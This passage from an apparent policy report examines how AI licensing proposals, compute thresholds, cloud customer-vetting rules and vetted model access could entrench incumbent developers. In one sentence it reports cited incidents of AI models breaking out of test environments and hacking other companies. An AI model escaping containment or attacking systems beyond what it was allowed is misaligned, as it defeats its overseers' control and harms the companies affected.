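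Many of the necessary tests have yet to be invented, which is a problem for whoever carries them out. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives this as the reason to license private verifiers instead of paying a government body to run tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI also depend on methods that do not yet exist. If that is right, a model could pass every test and still help an attacker, and approval would depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Companies that can run hundreds of extra experiments, and employ the people who designed the existing ones, are better placed to satisfy a reviewer who isn't sure what to ask for.

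SAFE's government evaluators would work inside the companies and could see more than outsiders who receive a finished model, but they would be scarce. If an agency had 60 qualified evaluators and placed ten with each of the five leading developers, ten would remain for everyone else, and a newcomer might wait months for an evaluation. Private verifiers could probably hire faster than the agency, but the leading developers could book most of the verifiers' time.

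The regulator may be thinly staffed. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill relies on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post created only by a line in the bill's definitions. That official would have 180 days to issue the main rules. With so little time, the office would probably borrow standards and staff from the companies that know the subject best, which would make regulatory capture easier.

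### Who decides, and on what standard

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. SAFE would do that. Newcomers can also plan for a published standard more easily than for a reviewer's general impression of safety, because they can find out in advance what their model has to achieve.

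Under FRONTIER's July text, verifiers apply a looser test to very large developers. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, certain harmful acts by the model without human oversight, or a loss of control.

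If a licensing authority weighed every model's benefits against its risks, this seemingly neutral test could favour popular models. Suppose two models each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected harm of $10 million. One has 100 million users and is worth $10 a year to each of them, so its benefits are $1 billion and it passes easily. The other is worth the same to each user but has only 500,000 of them, so its benefits are $5 million and it fails, although it is no more dangerous. In reality, a model with more users also has more potential attackers, which would narrow the difference. An open-weight model might have large benefits that nobody can count because the developer doesn't know who uses it.

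The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already get from a source other than a foundation model. This is a limited form of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A developer can point to a textbook that answers the same question, but not to a competitor's model that does. This limit is sensible because developers could otherwise use each dangerous release to justify the next. But it puts latecomers at a disadvantage, since they may have to remove a capability that an incumbent released before the law took effect.

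SAFE raises a different difficulty, because it could prevent challengers from catching up with the leader. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Such limits could delay capabilities that attackers would exploit, but their effect on competition depends on the form they take. If a leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger scores 50, and both may improve by 20% a year, their scores after five years are about 249 and 124. The challenger still has half the leader's capability, and the gap has grown from 50 points to 124. The challenger can never catch up while both improve at the permitted rate. A fixed ceiling would let the challenger close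 the gap, because the leader would have to stop there while the challenger kept improving. A growth limit that applied only at the frontier would also let the challenger catch up, at least until the limit covered it too.

Both SAFE and the July version of FRONTIER give the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, the power to stop a model. According to BillTrack50's summary, the July version lets the Secretary suspend or restrict development or deployment when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Emergencies may require one person to decide quickly, but a company that depends on an official's approval for its next product has a reason to please that official in other matters.

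### Delay and appeal

The government needs time to set up a licensing system and then to review each model. Under SAFE, most measures would take effect only after 18 months, though Hashim and colleagues say the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Even a short review can be expensive, because AI capability loses value quickly. One estimate Nicolas cites is that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a model delayed by six months can sell for only about a third of what it would have sold for at the start.

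Requiring approval for every update would repeat the delay. A developer that improves its model every two months can't submit each version to a three-month review without falling further behind, so it will combine changes or stop making small ones. An authority could review only significant changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are significant. A mistake could delay a harmless update or exempt a dangerous one. For example, a modest update to a chatbot could make it much better at finding software flaws.

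How much an appeal helps a small developer depends on who has to go to court. A June 2026 draft that preceded FRONTIER put the burden on the government. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner. Under a licence, the developer cannot sell until the authority agrees, so the developer has to sue. An incumbent can afford a year of litigation, but a start-up could go out of business before it wins. The government's burden can also be too heavy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft from Anthropic would arguably make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today. SAFE's sponsors promise due process, but a small company needs a hearing that is quick as well as fair.

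### Airlines and the question of need

Airline licensing in the United States was an extreme case of approval keeping newcomers out. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, to carry passengers between states. The board first licensed the trunk airlines, which already flew the main routes. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to join them and granted none, according to *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982) by Stephen Breyer, who had worked on a Senate investigation of the board. It did admit smaller airlines to local routes.

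The obstacle for new interstate airlines was getting the Civil Aeronautics Board's permission, not meeting safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration handled safety separately. The board asked whether "public convenience and necessity" required the new service, and existing airlines could argue at its hearings that it didn't. Airlines that stayed within one state, such as Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas, did not need the board's permission but still had to meet federal safety rules. They were able to enter the market, and they charged far less than the major interstate airlines did over similar distances. When Congress opened the interstate market in 1978, new airlines entered it too, and they still needed safety certification.

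An AI licence limited to safety therefore need not close the market as the board did. An authority that also weighed benefits would be more like the board, because an incumbent could argue that the public gains little from a fifth model much like the other four. Regulators also have more room to refuse licences on doubtful grounds, because nobody has as much experience with frontier models as inspectors in the 1970s had with what makes an aircraft fail.

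### Why drug makers with a record may wait less

Approval can favour established companies even when officials treat everyone fairly. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed this argument in *Protection without Capture* (2004), a study of how a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on new products. The regulator learns about a product over time and worries that approving a harmful one would damage its reputation. It can be sure about a familiar company sooner than about an unknown one, so older and larger companies may win approval faster even if nobody has bribed or lobbied the regulator.

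When an authority counts a good record as evidence of safety, a newcomer needs more tests to win approval than an established company, even if its product is just as safe. Statisticians measure how much is known about a quantity by its precision, and independent tests of the same quality each add the same amount. Suppose the authority approves a product when the precision of its safety estimate reaches 2, and each test adds 0.1. An established company whose record already provides a precision of 1 needs 10 more tests, while a newcomer whose record provides only 0.25 needs 18.

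*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter et al., 2010) also found that later drugs for a disease tended to wait longer for the FDA's decision than the first ones. Patients press less hard for another treatment once they have one. The second or third AI model with a given ability could likewise wait longer for approval, which would help whichever company came first, large or small.

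Both findings make it difficult to prove capture from waiting times, and they suggest that even an honest AI regulator would impose a burden. The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug's chemical composition doesn't change after approval. Developers keep changing their models, so an AI company's record may soon be out of date. Familiarity can also hurt a company. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs justifies SAFE partly by pointing to incidents in which AI companies' models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. A regulator that remembered those incidents might trust an unknown developer more than the developers of those models.

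### China's registration system

China has required something close to a licence for public chatbots since August 2023. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice the provider needs the regulator's acceptance before launching. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally or for research.

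A 2024 technical standard requires providers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those in a set it should answer. Some of the banned content concerns crime and violence, but much of it is political. The system is therefore a poor guide to what a licence could do against biological weapons, though it is more useful as evidence of how licensing affects market entry.

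The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The first group, in August 2023, included products from the technology giants Baidu and ByteDance, but also from the young companies Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, the last of which was only a few months old. This system is very open compared with the American aviation board. Companies without a long record were approved within months, perhaps because the government wanted a large AI industry and published numerical targets for providers to meet.

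The count is imperfect evidence because many registered services are specialised products that don't compete with the leading models, and because it leaves out applicants who gave up or were turned away. The leading American chatbots are also missing from the lists, so Chinese developers don't compete with them at home. Most importantly, hundreds of companies could enter the market, but all of them had to train their models to avoid subjects the government had banned, so licensing concentrated political control in China without limiting the market to a few developers.

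### The moat and who can afford a licence

Critics of licensing call it a moat, meaning a lasting protection against competitors. They argue that incumbents can bear the delay, know the officials and have already released the models that earn their income, so every additional requirement makes them safer from competition. The usual reply is that the few companies that can afford to train a covered model can also afford a licence. The compliance estimates support this reply, but only for the cost of paperwork.

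The reply leaves out the risk of refusal, which costs a developer more on average as its investment grows. If a company spends $4 billion on a model and has an 80% chance of approval, an approved model has to earn $5 billion for the company to break even on average. A familiar incumbent might have a 95% chance and need only about $4.2 billion. The difference of about $800 million is far above any of the compliance estimates, and it falls on the kind of well-funded challenger that would be unharmed according to the reply. These figures treat a refused model as worthless. If the developer can repair it and apply again, the loss is smaller and comes mostly from delay.

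A licence can also help a challenger. A hospital that would otherwise keep to well-known suppliers, as websites did under the GDPR, might buy from an unknown developer if a public authority had approved the developer's model, much as patients take drugs from manufacturers they have never heard of. For this to work, the approval must give customers reliable information about the model, and it must come soon enough for the developer to stay in business while it waits. The public register of large developers in FRONTIER's July version, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes, would identify the developers under supervision but wouldn't certify that a model is safe.

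The claim that only a few companies can afford covered models also weakens as training becomes cheaper. *SB 53 FAQs* estimates that a run at 10²⁶ operations, FRONTIER's starting point, already costs only high tens of millions of dollars. Many more companies can afford that than the handful the bill's supporters have in mind. The $1 billion spending test exempts most of them, but a licensing requirement that started at the same amount of compute and had no such test would apply to them all.

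A licensing rule might even reach companies that have trained very little. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the July bill counts the original training run together with any later substantial modification. A start-up that downloads an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adapts it for lawyers might therefore have a frontier model, depending on how regulators read the definition. The start-up would escape the main duties under FRONTIER's tiers, but a licensing rule without tiers might require it to get approval for a product that cost $100,000 to make.

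Exempting small companies works only as long as they can't build anything dangerous. Under the July text, regulators may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If falling costs let a developer below those thresholds train a dangerous model, regulators could not move that developer into the "large" tier unless Congress changed the law.

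## Compute thresholds and what happens as capability gets cheaper

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to decide which models to cover. Legislators would rather single out models that can help someone make a pathogen, but nobody can test a model before it exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

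### Why laws count computing power

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, discusses how a developer can calculate training compute from its hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and running time. The design method uses a rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer plans these numbers before training starts, so it knows months ahead whether a law will apply.

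Erben and colleagues add that more compute has generally meant more capability, and that a cloud company could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code. Compute use also rises with spending, and that link matters most for competition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run costs, and a university laboratory far below the threshold has no new duties.

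By this reasoning, a compute threshold should cause little entrenchment, but only while dangerous models stay expensive. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

### The main thresholds

| Rule | Compute threshold | Size test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
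| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Report to the federal government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents; large developers also need a public safety framework | In force |
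| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California | Similar to California; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay the regulator's costs | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. According to PPC Land, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), published that September, still lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force.

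California and New York use both compute and revenue thresholds. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish basic facts with each release, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only a developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. A start-up below the revenue threshold that trains an equally large model has to provide little more than a product description unless a safety incident occurs.

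New York first based its size test on spending. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. As signed in December 2025, the act treated a developer as large if its total spending on computing for such models exceeded $100 million, according to Mondaq. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, and she signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Like FRONTIER's revenue test, it spares start-ups that have spent heavily on training but sold little, although spending is better evidence of what a model can do. The amended text, the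 New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

### The same capability, three years later

Illustrative figures show how quickly a compute threshold can become ineffective. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 69.4 million chip-hours, which costs about $139 million and takes a little over three months on 30,000 chips. Suppose also that better training methods cut the number of operations needed to reach the same capability by two-thirds each year.

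| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | Cost of the run | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $139 million | At the threshold | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million | No | Barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | No | No |

The assumed price is about right for recent models. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $50 million at that price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it actually cost a few tens of millions of dollars. *SB 53 FAQs* estimates that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost high tens of millions, somewhat less than the $139 million in the example. None of these figures includes staff or failed experiments.

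The rate of improvement is less certain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, the run in the example would cost $8.7 million after three years instead of $5 million. Chips have also improved, doubling the computing power that a dollar buys about every two years, and the two trends together would bring the cost down to $3.1 million. There is less evidence on language models. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These measurements are old and the same rates may not apply to the largest models of 2026, but tripling each year is not an extreme assumption.

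### Why the leaders stay ahead while capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance. In their example, after two years a start-up can spend $15 million to train a model that used to cost $139 million. A company that still spends $139 million gets a model that would have cost $1.25 billion at the start.

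Their model chains two functions. Spending *i* buys a number of operations *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which depends on the quality of the training methods. Both functions improve over time, so the same spending yields higher performance and the same performance requires less spending, but the biggest spender still gets the highest performance. The leaders have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap, and they keep some of their better methods to themselves.

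Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the models of the largest spenders and reach everyone else later. Pilz and colleagues see this delay as a chance to prepare. Leading developers could tell governments what their models can do and use those models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. Oversight of the leaders addresses the worst risks "at least for a time". In the example, that time is short because the cost falls from $139 million to $5 million in three years.

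A single compute threshold can't address both misuse and market power. A company's power over its customers depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, so a threshold for market power should follow the frontier. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough, so a threshold for misuse should fall as the dangerous capability takes less compute to reach.

### Leaving, lowering or raising the threshold

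Suppose the model in the example can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the law requires safety tests above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the legislature doesn't change the threshold, a year later developers can train a model with the same ability below it, without testing. The EU's lower threshold would cover such a model for about another year. Meanwhile, as developers buy more chips, a fixed threshold requires tests for a growing number of ordinary models that are no more dangerous than their competitors.

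To keep covering the dangerous ability, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the third year. Anyone with $5 million could then train a covered model, including many start-ups and perhaps a large university project. A $2 million compliance bill equals 1.4% of the cost of the original training run, but it would add 39% to the cost of this one. By the fifth year the threshold would be 4 × 10²³ FLOP, a run would cost under $600,000, and regulators would have a great many models to supervise. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, fewer than half of them prominent enough for its main dataset.

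Erben and colleagues recommend the opposite course. They would use thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improving algorithms make it increasingly hard to track a fixed level of capability by compute. This keeps the regulator's workload steady and exempts newcomers, but it also ignores capabilities that have already spread. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A threshold that rose at that pace from 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years, about 1,700 times what the pathogen model would then need.

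California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that the law should track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. From 1 January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But its task is to keep them focused on developers at the frontier, so its reviews are more likely to lead to a higher threshold than to the inclusion of cheaper models.

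For smaller developers, a high threshold is the best of the three options. The danger to competition comes later, if someone uses a cheap model in a serious attack and the legislature responds by lowering the threshold. A rule written for five or ten rich companies would then apply to hundreds of others, and the legislature would probably have little time to adapt its requirements to them.

### How many models cross the line

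In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models developers will have released above each compute threshold. They project the world's total AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and assume that 40% of it goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when the largest models took most of it. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, its ranges contained every count they checked.

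| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP (median and 90% range) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP (median and 90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's separate forecast is similar, with about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large, with low and high scenarios for 2027 of about 10 and 80 models. A regulator's workload would be much steadier if the threshold moved with the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

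Counts of actual models take time to collect, so Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP runs only to mid-2025. It contains 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out 22 others. The 33 are roughly on course for the forecast of 45 by the end of 2025, but are only a minimum for late 2026. Of these, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

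A count of models also overstates the number of companies. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other nine developers include Meta and Nvidia, but also three young companies: Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. The EU's threshold has therefore never applied only to the largest companies. Mistral's first large model is on the list with an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. California's revenue test narrows the field much more, and Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies.

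Outsiders find it hard to tell which developers are over a threshold. Brookings writes that no current model meets California's 10²⁶ threshold, while Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at more than four times that number. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it over the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check what developers report. A newcomer that reports honestly could end up with duties that a less candid competitor avoids.

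### Capability that training compute misses

Even an accurate count of training compute can understate a model's capability, because developers have other ways to improve a model. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it some of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The act as signed, before it was amended, covered distilled models only if their computing cost more than $5 million, which exempted student projects but not serious start-ups. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation. That helps small developers but leaves an obvious gap for capable models distilled with little compute.

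Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Freshfields reports that under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. DLA Piper notes that the guidelines are not binding. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $18 million at the prices in the example. Few start-ups would reach it, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so the rule does little to stop malicious users from doing so. The California and New York laws add fine-tuning compute to that of the original training run, but they don't make clear whether this applies to a developer that adapts another company's model.

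None of the threshold regimes that Ansari compares counts computation at the time of use, which may be their biggest gap. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Suppose a small model writes a working cyberattack in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 99.4% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can find it by running each program against a test computer. This works much less well for a pathogen, where each attempt could take weeks in a laboratory. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that relies heavily on longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

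Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari summarises, concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base regulation on. Erben and colleagues partly agree, saying that the link between the first phase of training and a model's capability has weakened as developers rely more on reasoning at the time of use and on synthetic training data. Frequent updates also make it hard to say when a developer has made a new model. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, objects that a threshold in FLOP conflicts with the EU's intention to keep its law neutral between technologies.

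### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders reply that a threshold is meant to screen models, not to measure their danger. Kumar and Manning describe it as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, and Ansari accepts it as a useful pre-screen for the training stage. Erben and colleagues judge that other measures would do worse. On this view, it matters little if a harmless model crosses the threshold, as long as the examination is quick and the developer then has no further duties.

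The argument that a compute threshold is only a first filter, used to choose which models to examine, is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, though a small company would still have to pay for the examination. It is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because examining the chosen models carefully doesn't catch the ones the filter misses. As training gets cheaper, more of the danger shifts to models below the threshold.

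In such cases, the EU can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its test results or the number of people it reaches, even if training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. This could harm competition less than lowering the threshold, because it would burden only the small developer whose model is dangerous, not every developer of the same size. But Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that in February 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to the rules on criteria for designating these models. Officials would also have to find and test models that developers had not been required to report.

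## Know-your-customer rules for computing power and model access

A compute threshold relies on developers to report their own training runs. Cloud companies could check those reports, because they already track how many hours each customer uses their chips. Know-your-customer rules would require them to do so for the customers who rent the most, and trusted access applies similar checks to the users of a model. Checks on compute can burden small cloud companies and give large ones power over the developers they serve. Vetted access to models can give the chosen customers a lead over their competitors.

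### How a cloud company would check its customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how a cloud company would check its customers. The cloud company would first identify the customer from its proof of incorporation, its directors, and everyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. The cloud company would check these details against government registers and ask what the computing power was for.

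The cloud company would then measure use in chip-hours, which it can convert into FLOP, and issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. On the illustrative chips used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69.4 million chip-hours. A customer renting 30,000 chips would trigger the warnings after 48 and 77 days and reach the threshold after 96. The company would cut off a customer that hadn't passed the identity check by then.

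Cloud companies would also report customers to the authorities if they fit a government description of high risk. Possible signs include being on the US export blacklist, having unclear funding, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. Such a large request might indicate a dangerous project, but it could also come from a well-funded newcomer trying to overtake the leaders. The government could order the cloud company to pause or end the customer's service. This is an advantage over export controls on hardware, since nobody can recall a chip after it has left the country.

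Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because they proposed starting with a threshold near the compute used for GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. They also noted that development involves repeated trial runs, so a customer's total use can be two to four times that of the final run. A rule that counted total use would therefore put some developers over a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold even if their final run used only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

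### The 2024 proposal to check every foreign customer

The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies verify all their foreign customers, however little they rented, and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted the accounts of particular people, or of customers in countries with many attackers. President Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

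Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized providers, cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review. A provider with 10,000 foreign customers would spend $390,000 at Commerce's estimate and $5 million to $45 million at the banks' rates. The banks' rates are probably too high for a simple cloud account, and the survey came from Fenergo, a company that sells software for such reviews. But providers may also have to run more checks than Commerce assumed, because they can't be sure which customers are American without verifying everyone. The coalition expected companies with enough resources to do more than the rule required, and smaller ones to face constant legal uncertainty.

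Critics also doubted that the identity checks would work. According to the coalition, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security concluded in 2023 that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. Some comments to Commerce also argued that such attackers know how to avoid them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank, warned of new privacy risks for customers and harm to American cloud companies' competitiveness.

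The proposal offered an exemption to providers with good programmes for deterring abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a consortium through which providers might qualify. Small companies could share the fixed cost through the consortium, provided larger members didn't set terms that the small companies couldn't meet.

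### The licensing rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. The US Commerce Department took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this exception by regulating the chips that go into the data centres.

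According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Linked data centres count together, and an operator that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence. Operators that already serve such a customer have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

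The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate customers' direct and indirect owners. The Bureau had already attached similar conditions to some chip exports in January, requiring buyers to screen remote users and applicants to list those from China, Russia and several other countries.

The November rule is a narrow misuse control. The bureau justifies it partly by the danger of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It can stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model on rented American chips without a licence, but because it selects customers by nationality, it does not stop a terrorist group from renting through a company with European owners.

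The rule also gives American cloud companies an advantage abroad. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for chips that Amazon could install in the same city without a licence. American companies of any size can qualify for the exception, but those that already build data centres around the world can make the most use of it.

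### When the cloud company is also a rival

Google competes with Anthropic, rents it computing power and owns part of it. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI, and so is Amazon with Anthropic. A law that requires these companies to vet their customers would also give them information about their competitors. A cloud company already knows from its own records how many chips a developer uses. Vetting would add who funds the developer and what the chips are for, which could reveal when a new model is coming.

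The check also gives the cloud company a legitimate reason for delay. Suppose a start-up has reserved 30,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and the cloud company holds up the training run for two weeks while it investigates one of the start-up's investors. The start-up pays about $20 million for idle chips. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the cloud company was being careful or protecting its own model.

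Losing customers is expensive, which should discourage such abuse, but a cloud company that owns shares in a leading developer could still gain from it. In the same example, the full run would bring the cloud company $139 million. If the company also owned 10% of a leading developer worth $1 trillion, and the start-up's success reduced that developer's value by 0.2%, the company would lose $200 million on its shares.

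*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records, verify customers and sometimes enforce rules against them. The paper acknowledges that American and British authorities were examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers, but predicts that the scheme would have little effect on competition because it would cover only the largest cloud companies and customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This narrow scope limits paperwork, but the cloud companies would still have a conflict of interest, because the customers they police would be those most likely to compete with their own models.

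Customer checks don't cover models that a cloud company trains for itself, because there is no outside customer to check. Both papers suggest covering internal use too. Otherwise, Google could train a model without the checks it had to impose on a rival. The conflict of interest would also be smaller if cloud companies only measured use and a public authority decided whom to refuse, or if cloud companies had to give fair access.

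### Vetted access to models

The developer of a model can often see what users ask it to do, which a cloud company normally can't. But in computer security, the developer can't always tell attackers from defenders by their requests, because both want the model to find flaws in the same software. Developers have therefore based access partly on who the user is.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a handful of partners access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities that the company unveiled in April 2026. OpenAI set up a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, the two developers chose who could use their most powerful models and often included major enterprise customers. The White House then moved to control the lists in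 July.

A developer that cared only about security would choose many major customers for model access, because large companies run networks and software that millions of people depend on. Choosing them therefore isn't proof of favouritism. But such a developer would also choose small teams that maintain widely used free software, however little they spent on AI, while a developer that wanted to reward its best customers would have no reason to include those teams.

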